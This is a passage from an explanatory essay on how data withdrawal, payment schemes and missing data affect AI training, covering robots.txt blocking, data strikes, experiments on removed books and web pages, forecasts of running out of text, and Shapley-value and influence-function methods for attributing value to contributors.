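Competition from AI images is harder to fix with money. PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025) reports that users had uploaded more than 300 million AI images to Adobe Stock in three years, about as many as the photographs it had gathered in twenty. A $50 training fee won't keep a photographer in business if she loses $2,000 a year in sales to such images. A larger fee could keep her working if she had to supply new pictures to earn it. A fee for her old pictures would only offset part of the loss, and in Luo and colleagues' model, a platform might then promote AI images more aggressively.

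The main problem on Stack Overflow is the loss of questions, which paying people for answers would not solve. To recover the questions, someone would have to pay programmers to write up the problems they now solve in private chats, or persuade them to share the chats.

Loss of visitors is the easiest of the three to compensate for with money. Suppose a gardening site earns $20 for every thousand visits and loses 38,000 visits a month to AI summaries. It loses $760 a month, and a monthly payment of that amount for the use of its pages would restore its budget. Whether the site spent the money on new articles would depend partly on whether they brought in more income.

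Visitors to a volunteer-run site bring more than advertising revenue, because some of them correct a mistake, answer a question or become regular contributors. *Good Question!* cites Taraborelli's 2015 "paradox of reuse", the idea that the more useful a site's content becomes elsewhere, the less reason people have to visit and join the community that produces it. A payment from Google to the site's owner would not replace the contributors lost this way.

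### Shutting out the crawlers

Owners can also withdraw data that already exists. A website can use a file called robots.txt to list which crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, should stay away. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) checked the million most popular websites in August and September 2025 and found that 10.6% blocked OpenAI's GPTBot, 9.1% Anthropic's ClaudeBot and 8.9% Google-Extended, the label that controls use of a site's content in Google's Gemini models. Some of these owners may dislike crawlers in general, since 4% of sites blocked even Google's search crawler.

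Many site owners seem to consider what they get in return for access. Only 6% blocked the crawler of Perplexity, an AI search engine that can send readers back. More than 14% of news and entertainment sites blocked GPTBot, compared with 4% of shopping sites, presumably because retailers want chatbots to have information about their products. Some news outlets blocked the popular AI crawlers except the one run by a developer that had bought a licence.

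That last group is the most direct sign that payment opens access to existing data, but it doesn't show that anyone wrote more. A count of websites doesn't measure how much data is missing, because a newspaper's archive counts the same as a one-page site. It also doesn't measure how much the missing pages matter to a model.

A developer can also ignore robots.txt. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, a 2025 study cited in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), found that compliance was inconsistent. Some news sites therefore also set their servers to refuse any visitor that identifies itself as an AI crawler, according to *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025). A crawler that hides its identity can still get through. Between September 2023 and May 2025, reputable news sites kept adding to their lists of unwelcome crawlers. If less reputable sites still allow crawlers,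 a developer that obeys the rules will end up with a worse selection of news.

Paywalls and login pages are harder to get past, but they also turn away human readers. Reddit may lose readers this way if it goes ahead with its login-only test. Blocking a company's AI can also cause a site to lose visitors if that company sends it traffic. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) cites a June 2026 report by the trade publication Digiday that Google's AI opt-out gave publishers a choice "they can't safely use".

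### Data strikes

In a data strike, data producers jointly withhold or delete their data to pressure those who use it. *Good Question!* describes Vincent and colleagues' argument that contributors hold "data leverage" because search engines and AI models depend heavily on sites such as Wikipedia and Stack Overflow. It judges that, so far, those who use the data have instead had leverage over contributors.

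There have been small protests. When Stack Overflow announced its partnership with OpenAI, some users deleted or rewrote their old posts, according to *An Empirical Study of OpenAI API Discussions on Stack Overflow* (2025). A DeviantArt member told Dazed, in *'I feel betrayed'*, "I just deleted it all". The interviews in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) describe "reluctant" contributors who would remove their data from training sets if they could, but often their only real option is to leave the platform.

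People who withhold data have less leverage than striking factory workers, because developers can keep training on old posts, while a factory needs new labour every day. If a hundred Stack Overflow users each deleted a thousand answers, they would remove less than 0.3% of the archive's 36 million, and developers would already have copies. The deletions would first hurt other programmers looking for help. On Unsplash, pictures in the AI dataset were slightly less likely to disappear than comparable ones, at about 7% against 9%. Photographers showed their resentment by adding fewer new pictures.

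A strike in which people withheld new work would threaten developers more, particularly where they need recent material. But it would require thousands of strangers to give up an audience at the same time, and anyone who kept posting would get more attention.

### Would payment bring the work back?

There is very little direct evidence on how compensation affects the quantity and quality of training data, and Peukert and colleagues end their paper by calling for research on it. Developers can clearly get new data by paying people to produce it, as Mercor's experts show. It is less clear whether payment would persuade volunteers and independent artists to resume sharing their work.

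The closest test comes from Unsplash+, a subscription service that Unsplash started in October 2022. It pays contributors and forbids the use of their pictures for AI. Photographers with work in the AI dataset were three times as likely to have joined as those in the comparison group. They may have wanted the money, the ban or both. They were also more prolific, and Unsplash chooses whom to admit, so some of the difference could have existed without the dataset. If pictures on Unsplash+ don't count as ordinary uploads, part of the late decline in uploads may be due to photographers moving there.

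A proper test would offer payment to some contributors at random, let others opt out of AI training but not pay them, and count what each group uploads. It would have to run for a long time, because lost trust may not return quickly. Lin describes a study by Huang, Fu and Ghose of LOFTER, another art platform, where artists published 40% to 50% fewer works after it introduced an image generator, and still published less after it removed the generator.

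Small payments might lead people to produce less than they would for nothing. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) sent students from door to door to collect for charity. Students promised 1% of the takings collected less than those promised nothing. Students promised 10% collected more than the 1% group, but no more than the unpaid group. Economists call this effect crowding out. A fee can make people see a good deed as a badly paid job. Reddit users, who would each get 46 cents a year from an equal split of Google's money, might well react like the 1% group. However, an experiment on charity collectors can't establish how forum users or professional photographers would behave.

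A paid scheme would also have to tell people what it was buying, which can change the data they provide. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026), in *Opting In?*, had people play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the split is rejected, neither gets anything. The researchers told some players that their choices would train an AI for future participants. Most of those who had a choice agreed to take part, and most skipped the explanation. Players who agreed without reading it behaved like players who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, a longer explanation made no further difference.

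The readers chose to read the explanation, so they may have cared more about fairness from the start. But if the explanation did change their behaviour, they were giving up money to set an example for the AI. A developer that bought such data would get a mixture of ordinary choices and choices meant to teach the AI, and might not be able to tell them apart from the records alone.

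## How much does missing data slow AI progress?

When photographers stop uploading and newspapers block crawlers, AI developers have less data to train on. Their models perform worse only if the missing data contained something the remaining data lacks. Researchers have tested this by training models that differ only in their data and by looking for traces of particular books in commercial models. So far, general-purpose language models have lost little from missing data. The losses are clearer in medicine and in languages with few speakers.

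### What a small loss of data costs

In many experiments, a model's error rate falls as training data grows, following a power law:

E = k × D^(−β)

Here E is the error rate, D is the amount of data, k is a constant, and β sets how quickly errors fall as data increases. In the image-recognition results that Jones and Tonetti cite, errors fell by 5% to 6% each time the number of pictures doubled, which corresponds to a β of about 0.08. The table uses that value.

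| Change in the amount of data | Change in the error rate |
|---|---|
| 8% less | +0.7% |
| Half as much | +5.7% |
| Twice as much | −5.4% |
| Ten times as much | −17% |
| A thousand times as much | −42% |

Halving the error rate takes nearly 5,800 times as much data. By the same arithmetic, losing a small share of the data raises the error rate only slightly. A system that mislabels 10% of pictures would mislabel about 10.07% after losing 8% of its training data.

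The formula assumes that the missing data resembles what is left. If every page about a rare skin disease vanished from the web, the total amount of text would hardly change, but a new model couldn't answer questions about the disease. Owners don't withdraw pages at random, so researchers have to test what happens when particular kinds of data go missing.

### Websites that opt out

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured what a developer gives up by obeying robots.txt. Their "data compliance gap" is the difference in test scores between a model trained on a whole web collection and one trained only on pages whose owners allow AI crawlers. They took FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and removed the sites that were blocking AI crawlers in January 2025, including pages from years earlier. This removed 8% of the tokens, the words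 and fragments of words that a language model processes.

They then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. Across ten tests of general knowledge and common sense, the model trained on everything averaged 42.5% and the compliant model averaged 42.8%. A third model, whose training data also excluded the pages of 1,158 news publishers, averaged 42.6%.

The compliant model's tiny lead comes from a single test, without which the model trained on everything would be ahead by 0.3 points. More importantly, models this small barely beat guessing on several of the tests. The model trained on everything got 20.8% on a test where guessing would get 20%, and 32% on one where guessing would get 25%. When neither model has learned much, the missing pages can't make much difference. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that larger models memorise more, so the gap could be wider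 for them.

Each model also trained on the same number of tokens, so the experiment measures the effect of losing particular pages, not of having less data. By the power law, losing that much data would add less than 1% to the error rate.

The missing news pages mattered so little partly because blogs and other sites had republished the articles. The share of documents containing fifty consecutive words that matched the *New York Times* therefore fell only from 0.35% to 0.27% in the compliant collection. When a newspaper blocks crawlers, it removes its own copy of an article, but developers can still use many others.

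In medicine, however, the blocked data did make a difference. Fan and colleagues took a compliant model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without pages from blocked medical sites such as WebMD and the publisher BioMed Central. The medical pages raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on a set of health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. Restoring blocked news or science sites brought no consistent gain on tests of those subjects.

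This evidence is suggestive, but it rests on two small differences. In a shorter run, the medical pages slightly lowered the score on biomedical research. The nine medical sites also held about 10 billion tokens, compared with 1 billion for the ten news sites, so they may have helped more simply because they contained more text.

### Guessing names from pirated books

Jia and Nagaraj (2025), in *Cloze Encounters*, tested large commercial models instead. They couldn't retrain GPT-4o without certain books, so they looked for the effect of Books3, a collection of about 196,000 pirated books that a programmer had posted online for training AI.

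The study used 12,916 books, about half of them in Books3, and drew up to 100 short passages from each. Every passage contained one name, which was blanked out for the model to supply. In a passage from *The Lightning Thief*, for instance, somebody pulls his feet up onto a branch, and the right answer is Grover. The passage gives almost no clue, and people score about 0% on similar tests. GPT-4o got 11% right and Google's Gemini 16%.

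Simply comparing books inside and outside Books3 would be misleading, because a famous book is more likely both to be pirated and to appear in reviews and quotations. Jia and Nagaraj therefore used an instrument, something that changes a book's chance of being in Books3 but should not otherwise affect the model's score. Their instrument was the share of Books3 published in the same year as the book. Books3 contains far more books from some years than others, with nearly 14% of the collection dating from 2013 and 2014.

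Suppose that Books3 contains 80% of the sampled books from one year and 30% of those from another, and that a model scores 1.4 percentage points higher on the first year's books. A 50-point difference in coverage then corresponds to a 1.4-point difference in score, so the estimated effect of going from no coverage to full coverage is twice that, or 2.8 points.

Jia and Nagaraj estimate this gain for GPT-3.5. The gain was 2.3 percentage points for GPT-4o and between 1.0 and 1.3 for Claude, Gemini and a large Llama model from Meta, with no detectable gain for a small Llama model. They also report the two GPT results as relative improvements of 21% to 23%, which are much larger figures because the starting scores were low. The GPT models got two or three more names right in every hundred.

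Publication year could also affect scores because a model whose training data ended in 2021 can't have been trained on a book from 2022, whether or not Books3 included it. Adjusting for reviews and ratings barely changed the results, but it doesn't solve this problem. The results could also understate the effect, because Jia and Nagaraj got the text of all their books from the pirate library LibGen, so a developer that had trained on LibGen would have used the comparison books too.

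The legal scholar Matthew Sag accepts that the test can detect whether a model learned from a particular book, but in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance* he objects to calling the score "performance". Other researchers had already used the same test to measure memorisation, and a model's ability to fill in a character's name is almost no evidence of how well it translates, summarises or follows instructions. He argues that a better instrument would only give a more accurate estimate of the effect on recall.

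Sag is right about this, and the 21% to 23% figures shouldn't be used to estimate how much pirated books add to a model's general ability. Jia and Nagaraj also go too far in claiming to refute the view that any single source has a negligible effect, because they only asked about the contents of that source. Recall still has some value to a person asking about an obscure novel or a rare drug interaction, though a system could often look up the answer instead.

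Including a book in Books3 helped models most when the book had few reviews online. A model that lacks such a book has few summaries or quotations to learn from instead. For books with more than a thousand reviews, the estimated effect was negative, which Jia and Nagaraj call puzzling.

### Norwegian books and newspapers

Norway's culture ministry wanted evidence of how valuable books and newspapers are to language models before it designed a scheme to compensate authors. The National Library and two universities ran an experiment with the consent of rights holders, described in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024). They trained one model of 7 billion parameters on 40 billion words, mostly web pages, public documents and older works, and another on 82 billion words, including the books and newspapers that publishers control.

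The second model scored 6.7% higher on average across 28 tasks. But only about 26 billion of the 42 billion extra words came from protected books and newspapers. The researchers also added more foreign-language text to keep the balance between languages, so the protected works may not account for the whole gain.

To separate the types of writing, de la Rosa and colleagues gave the first model extra training on one collection at a time.

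| Text used in the extra training | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Non-fiction books and newspapers | +6.5% |
| Newspapers only | +6.4% |
| Non-fiction books only | +3.2% |
| Fiction only | −1.4% |

Part of the gains could come from the extra training itself, which the original model didn't get. Fiction lowered the average score despite the same amount of extra training. But the tasks covered skills such as translation, grammar and summarising, and none required the model to tell a story. The model trained on fiction wrote more varied text, so a firm building a writing assistant might value novels more than these scores suggest.

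Newspapers helped Norwegian models, but Fan and colleagues found that English models could do without them, most likely because so many other English pages carry the same facts. When the Norwegian researchers repeated their main comparison starting from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mostly on English, the protected works made very little difference.

They offer two explanations. Mistral 7B had already been trained on so much text that any addition might have helped less, as the power law implies. Alternatively, its developer might have trained it on similar protected works. Both models would then have been trained on some of that material, making it look less valuable than it is. Mistral hasn't disclosed enough about its training data for anyone to tell.

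The study also shows how easily researchers can lose data. After seeing the results, some rights holders objected to releasing the models trained on the smaller collection, which included some of their newspapers. The researchers removed about a billion words and trained replacement models, which performed about as well.

### Training only on openly licensed text

A developer can go further than obeying opt-outs and use only public-domain or openly licensed text. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, gathered eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including research papers, government documents, old books, computer code and answers from Stack Overflow and its sister sites. They used it to train two 7-billion-parameter models called Comma, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion.

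The first Comma model beat models of the same size and training budget on more than half of the tests, even though those models were trained on unlicensed text. It did especially well on programming and academic knowledge but worse on everyday common sense, perhaps because few people publish hobby blogs or sports pages under an open licence.

Kandpal and colleagues also ran a more controlled comparison, training identical smaller models on 28 billion tokens from different collections. Models trained on the open collection scored higher on the academic tests, but those trained on FineWeb, a filtered collection of ordinary web pages, scored higher on most of the others. Using only openly licensed text therefore weakened the models somewhat, mainly on the kinds of writing that people rarely license openly.

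Dataset size is a bigger obstacle. The models that Comma matched date from 2023 and 2024. Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model trained on 36 trillion tokens, outperformed Comma on most tests. Kandpal and colleagues had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to reach even 2 trillion tokens.

*MixtureVitae* (2025) adds AI-written text to permissively licensed material, and models trained on the mixture clearly outperform those trained on other permissively licensed collections. Kandpal and colleagues avoided AI-written text because it is unsettled whether anyone can openly license the output of a model trained on unlicensed works. A developer who uses text from such a model indirectly gets some of the benefit of those works.

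Developers that respect opt-outs have since worked on a much larger scale. A Swiss public project trained Apertus 1.0 on 15 trillion tokens and released it in 2025. *Apertus* (2025) reports that applying crawler blocks to older pages removed more text in English than in other languages. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the next version, which follows the same rules and comes in 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter sizes. The smaller model follows instructions better than every other model in the paper's comparison, including some whose developers keep their training data secret.

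Xu and colleagues nevertheless say that fully open models still trail "open-weight" ones, whose developers publish the parameters but usually not the data. Missing data may explain part of that gap, but developers of open-weight models have often also had more money for computing and staff.

### Forecasts that public text would run out

In 2022, the research group Epoch AI forecast that developers would use up high-quality text by 2026. Fortune (2024) reports that the group later changed this to between 2026 and 2032, partly because developers had learned to make better use of their data and to train on the same text several times. The revised version of *Will we run out of data?* by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) projected that training sets would match the entire stock of public human text in that same period if trends continued. Epoch AI estimated the usable stock at about 300 trillion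 tokens, with a 90% chance that it lies between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion.

The forecast period has begun, but the leading laboratories don't publish the size of their training sets, so outsiders don't know whether any laboratory has reached the limit. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, about an eighth of Epoch AI's central estimate. In mid-2026, researchers were still treating the limit as a near-future problem. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) calls it a "data wall" that developers are approaching.

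After reaching that limit, developers could no longer improve new models by adding public text, though existing models wouldn't get worse. With an exponent of 0.08, going from 36 trillion tokens to 300 trillion would cut the error rate by about 16%, assuming the added text was as good as the original. Developers would welcome that improvement, but they could look for it elsewhere. Villalobos and colleagues themselves suggested synthetic data, learning from fields where data is plentiful, and more efficient training.

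### Substitutes for new human text

The simplest substitute is to reuse the same text. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation* reviews experiments in which repeating a collection worked fairly well for about four passes and then added less and less. Developers can get more from each pass by discouraging the model from memorising its data and by combining several separately trained models. They can then keep running costs down by training a much smaller model to imitate the combination.

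Developers can also use AI to write new text. Text that a model writes without a source document tends to leave out rare facts and unusual phrasing, and successive models trained on such text can lose them altogether. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) therefore trains a generator to stay faithful to human documents while producing versions that help the model being trained. For example, it might turn a chapter on kidney disease into a set of questions and answers. This makes the chapter more useful for training, but it can't add information that was never collected, such as the result of a blood test nobody ran.

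Reinforcement learning also reduces the need for human examples. The model attempts a problem, software checks its attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Nobody has to write out a solution, because the software needs only a known answer to a mathematics problem or automatic tests for a program. Apertus 1.5's training included this kind of reinforcement learning. The model also has an optional mode in which it reasons at length before answering, which raises the smaller version's mathematics scores by up to 20 points. None of the experiments with missing text changed scores by close to that much, though they used different tests.

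### Rapid progress despite the limits

The leading developers' progress has sped up, which suggests that a shortage of human text is not holding them back. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic from August to October 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with the research itself. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) highlights METR's finding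 that no bottleneck or strongly diminishing return was in sight. A later METR report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), finds that public models are also improving rapidly in skills relevant to AI research.

The exact speed is uncertain. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other laboratories' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. But even the lowest estimate means faster progress, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a lack of public text has stalled the field.

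Human data may still matter despite this progress. Laboratories still pay heavily for new material through companies such as Mercor, so some of the progress must come from data that experts wrote for money. Laboratories might also have moved even faster with better access to hospitals' or companies' records. And much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, where software can most easily replace human examples.

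### Fields where data is scarce

In medicine and much of biology, missing measurements are harder to replace with reinforcement learning or synthetic text, because a model's guesses are slow to check. Software can check arithmetic in a fraction of a second, but finding out whether a drug works can take years of trials, and a developer can't run a trial for every guess. Models that predict the shapes of proteins depended on decades of laboratory results in public archives.

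The experiments described above provide little evidence about this kind of shortage. Fan and colleagues restored articles that had once been on the open web, which raised a small model's scores by about two points. Hospitals hold patient records and scans that have never been on the open web, so nobody can infer the value of a million labelled skin images from the effect of adding WebMD's pages.

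Robotics has a similar problem. The web has many instructions for folding a towel, but they don't cover how hard to grip it or what to do when a corner slips. Developers can collect this data by having people operate robots, which is slow, or they can have robots practise in simulation, where mistakes do no physical damage. Simulation works better for walking on a flat floor than for handling cloth, which is hard to simulate accurately. Videos of people doing housework may also help, although they don't show how hard people grip.

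Some of the best evidence about scarce data comes from firms rather than test scores. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman studied Chinese facial-recognition companies that won contracts from public security agencies. These contracts can give companies access to surveillance video that no private firm could collect. Some agencies had many more cameras than others, so Beraja and colleagues compared companies whose contracts came with a lot of data to those whose contracts came with little.

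Both groups of companies gained income and a government customer, but those with access to more data later released substantially more commercial software. Because data is nonrival, they could reuse what they had learned from police video in products for shops or offices. The comparison is imperfect because an agency with many cameras may also be a more demanding customer, and the number of products doesn't measure their quality. As evidence that access to data can change what a firm develops, it is still stronger than a benchmark. It doesn't show that the access was good for society, because the people filmed had no say and lost privacy.

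Languages other than English fall in between. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) collected 36 billion tokens of Dutch text that no other training collection contained, a thousandth of what Qwen3 trained on. *The German Commons* (2025) brings together 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text. Under the power law, a model trained on only a thousandth of the data would have an error rate about 74% higher. A Dutch or German developer can do much better by starting from a multilingual model, as the Norwegian researchers did with Mistral 7B. English text can then supply general knowledge, but it won't help much with local idioms, laws or news.

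### Large laboratories and academic groups

A data shortage that a large laboratory can solve with money may stop a university group. The laboratory can license a newspaper archive, commission work from experts, learn from its own users' conversations and use computing power to generate synthetic text. Most academic groups can do these things only on a small scale, if at all. The Norwegian project used 270,000 hours of processor time to train 17 modestly sized models, and needed a national library to get publishers to take part.

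Academic groups also need broader rights to the data than companies do. A company can train on a collection and keep it secret, but researchers who want others to check their work have to publish the collection, which means distributing copies. Kandpal and colleagues point out that copyright complaints forced the removal of the Pile, a widely used public training set that included Books3. A court ruling that training is fair use would let a university train on such books, but it wouldn't necessarily let it post them online for other scientists.

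## Can payment match what each contributor added?

Anthropic's settlement pays the same amount for every pirated book, but many researchers would rather see contributors paid according to what their data added. This requires data attribution, or estimating how much particular training data changed a model or one of its outputs. A developer that licenses a handful of large collections can measure their contributions by experiment. With millions of small works, it has to rely on estimates, which are currently mostly too noisy to base payments on.

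### Removing one source at a time

The most direct method is leave-one-out. The developer trains a model on everything, trains another without one source, and compares them. If *v* is the value of a model trained on a given set of sources, the score of source *i* is

*v*(all sources) − *v*(all sources except *i*)

Suppose a developer has three data sources. A and B are duplicates, perhaps two copies of the same medical handbook, and they add 60 to the model's value whether the developer uses one or both. C, a set of labelled scans, adds 30, so the full model is worth 90. Removing either A or B alone does not lower the model's value, because the other remains. Leave-one-out therefore pays A 0, B 0 and C 30, and two-thirds of the value goes to nobody. If the owners of A and B both withdraw their data because they earn nothing, the developer loses 60.

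### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids this problem. It pays each contributor the average of what they add across every possible order in which the contributors could join.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 60 | 30 |
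| B, C, A | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| **Average** | **30** | **30** | **30** |

Each source gets 30, and the payments add up to 90. For *n* sources, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(S with *i*) − *v*(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that leaves out source *i*, and |S| is the number of sources in the group. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S join before *i*. The second bracket is what *i* adds to that group.

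Only the Shapley value has all four properties listed in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024). It pays out the whole value, pays equal contributors equally, pays nothing to a source that adds nothing to any group, and lets a developer add up payments calculated separately for different outputs.

These properties make the division fair in a particular sense, but they don't guarantee that people produce the right data. Suppose A already exists and B's owner could compile the duplicate for 20. She would do it because she would be paid 30, even though the duplicate would add nothing to the model and would reduce the payment to A's owner by 30.

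Copying an existing file is even cheaper. If A's owner submits a second copy, each of the three identical files is the first to join a third of the time and earns 20. A's owner then gets 40, B's owner gets 20, and C still gets 30. With nine copies in total, A's owner would get 54 of the 60.

A developer can prevent this by calculating payments per owner instead of per file, but A's owner can respond by registering the copy under another name. The developer then has to check who is submitting data and whether the data duplicates something it already has. Exact copies are easy to find, but an AI-written paraphrase is harder to catch. Even a perfect duplicate check wouldn't show whether A's owner had copied the handbook from B's owner.

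### Estimating contributions without retraining

Calculating the Shapley value requires knowing the worth of every possible group of sources, and finding a group's worth means training a model on it. Three sources make eight groups, ten make 1,024, and thirty make more than a billion. No developer can train a model for every group when a large model has thousands of contributors.

*Fast-DataShapley* (2025) describes how an earlier method, Data Shapley, reduces the work by sampling. Data Shapley puts the training data in a random order, adds one item at a time and records the improvement. Later items usually add little, so once the gains become negligible, it counts the remaining items as adding nothing. It averages the results over many random orders. This is practical for small models, but it still requires repeated training.

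Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, calculate contributions while the model trains. Training consists of many small steps, each of which adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its error on a batch of texts. For any text, the gradient is a list of numbers showing how the error would change if each parameter rose slightly. A training text helps with a test question if learning from the text also reduces the error on the question. At each step, the text's credit is approximately

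*η* × (*g*_test · *g*_text)

where *η* is the size of the step, the two *g*'s are the gradients for the question and the text, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. In a model with two parameters, suppose the question's gradient is (2, 1), a text's gradient is (1, 1) and *η* is 0.01. The text earns a credit of 0.01 × (2 + 1) = 0.03. Another text with a gradient of (−1, 1) scores −0.01, because learning from it makes the answer slightly worse. Adding up the credits from every step gives the text's total.

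This takes almost no longer than ordinary training. A more accurate version also accounts for overlap, so that similar texts in the same batch share the credit, but it roughly doubles the training time. In a test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the fast version's estimates of how much each training step changed the error were generally within 10%, and the slower version's within 4%.

The method can credit a training text that an output doesn't resemble. When tested on a short story about a violinist, it ranked a Wikipedia passage about a musician roughly 146th among some 320,000 training texts, while a search for shared words ranked the passage about 20,900th. Wang, Mittal and colleagues conclude that owners should receive royalties even when an output doesn't copy their work. The ranking supports a connection between the passage and the story, but it doesn't show how much the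 passage was worth.

A single-run method also needs the test questions before training starts, and a developer can't know what its customers will ask next year. The developer could save snapshots of the model during training and calculate approximate credits later.

Influence functions work on a finished model. They estimate how an output would change if one training item had counted slightly more or less. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Computational Copyright*, give the formula as

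score = −*g*_output × H⁻¹ × *g*_item

where H, the Hessian, describes how the training error curves as the parameters change. It corrects the estimate for the way the rest of the training data holds the parameters in place. A model with a billion parameters would need a Hessian with a billion billion entries, so practical methods such as TRAK and LoGra compress the gradients first.

Compression saves storage but reduces accuracy. *LoRIF* (2026) reports the first reusable influence calculations for a model with 70 billion parameters. They cover 3.8 million examples from fine-tuning, a shorter stage that follows the main training run and uses far less text.

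### How accurate the estimates are

Researchers check an estimate by removing data, retraining the model and seeing whether it changes as predicted. Deng and colleagues did this with two models that write music as sequences of notes, removing random groups of training pieces and comparing the measured effects with the estimated ones. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.30 and 0.41. Even a correlation of 0.41 explains only about 17% of the variation in rank, so many musicians would receive the wrong payment, although Deng and colleagues call the estimates a viable basis for royalties.

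Several of the same researchers were more sceptical when they studied payments directly. In *What's a Credit Worth?*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) retrained an audio model 22 times, each time leaving out a different musician's catalogue. Two attribution methods ranked the musicians about equally well, but their scores differed in scale by a factor of roughly 1,000. A method can therefore rank musicians reasonably without showing whether the first should earn twice or fifty times as much as the second.

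Zhang and colleagues translate this noise into a contract. Their recommended royalty rate is

royalty rate = I / α

where I measures how closely the scores track true contributions, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a perfect measure, and α measures how much the musician dislikes an unpredictable income. For the typical musician in the test, I was about 0.05. With α at 2, she should get only about 2.4% of the revenue attributed to her as a royalty, plus a fixed fee. At most one of the 22 catalogues had scores accurate enough for royalties to do better than a fixed fee. None of 100 artists did in a second test with written melodies.

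In this model, better measurement alone wouldn't persuade a company to offer royalties. A company that cares only about profit always prefers a fixed fee, because it would have to compensate musicians for the risk that royalties bring. The recommended royalty depends on somebody also valuing a match between pay and contribution. The main model treats each catalogue's quality as fixed, so it leaves out the possibility that royalties encourage better music.

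Estimates for text are also less accurate when many documents contain the same information. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a language model invented facts, so they knew which documents it had learned them from. When one document taught each fact, the attribution method TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. When 50 documents taught each fact, it found fewer than 10% of them. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Simple word matching did well throughout, because the invented facts used distinctive terms.

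Part of the problem is that a model's gradient for a text shrinks as the model learns that text. If *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct next word, the usual gradient contains the factor 1 − *p*. At a probability of 99%, this factor is 0.01, so the words a model has learned best can have the smallest gradients. Yu and colleagues removed the factor and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document. With both changes, the share of correct documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points.

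A developer could exploit the same weakness to pay authors less. In *FU-AUTHOR*, Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny model on twenty classic books and treated fifteen of them as if their authors were owed money. An independent attributor using the TRAK method gave those authors 72 cents of each dollar. The researchers then trained the model further on those fifteen books while making it unlearn the other five, and the authors' share fell to 26 cents. When the attributor used LoGra instead, the share fell only to 60 cents. The developer didn't need to tamper with the data or know which method the attributor would use.

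Unlearning saved money but reduced the model's accuracy at predicting the next character in the authors' books from 68% to 48%. Keating and colleagues argue that the model kept the value of the books because another AI matched its writing to the right book more often than before, but imitating an author's style is only part of what a developer wants from a book. Further training on the books without any unlearning cut the authors' share to 65 cents and the model's accuracy to about 61%. A company probably wouldn't damage its model this much to save on royalties, but ordinary training decisions could still shift payments by accident.

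It is also unclear what a good score should reward. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites research showing that the most influential texts are not always the ones that state the fact in question, although the two match more closely in larger models. In *STRIDE* (2026), word matching had a correlation of only 0.08 to 0.10 with the results of retraining, so while it can find a text that states a fact, it is a poor guide to which texts changed the model. If a chatbot correctly names a river's source, payment could go to the geographer who recorded it or to the thousands of people whose writing taught the model to answer questions about rivers.

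Checking any method of measuring contributions takes too much computation on a large model. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) note that even approximate checks require retraining hundreds of times. They instead compared methods on practical tasks, such as finding toxic training examples. They found that no method was best at every task and that simpler tools sometimes did as well or better.

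### Splitting revenue by Shapley value

Wang, Deng and colleagues propose paying royalties each time a customer generates something. To value a group of sources, they ask how likely a model trained on those sources would be to produce the same output:

*v*(S) = log( *p*_S / *p*_0 )

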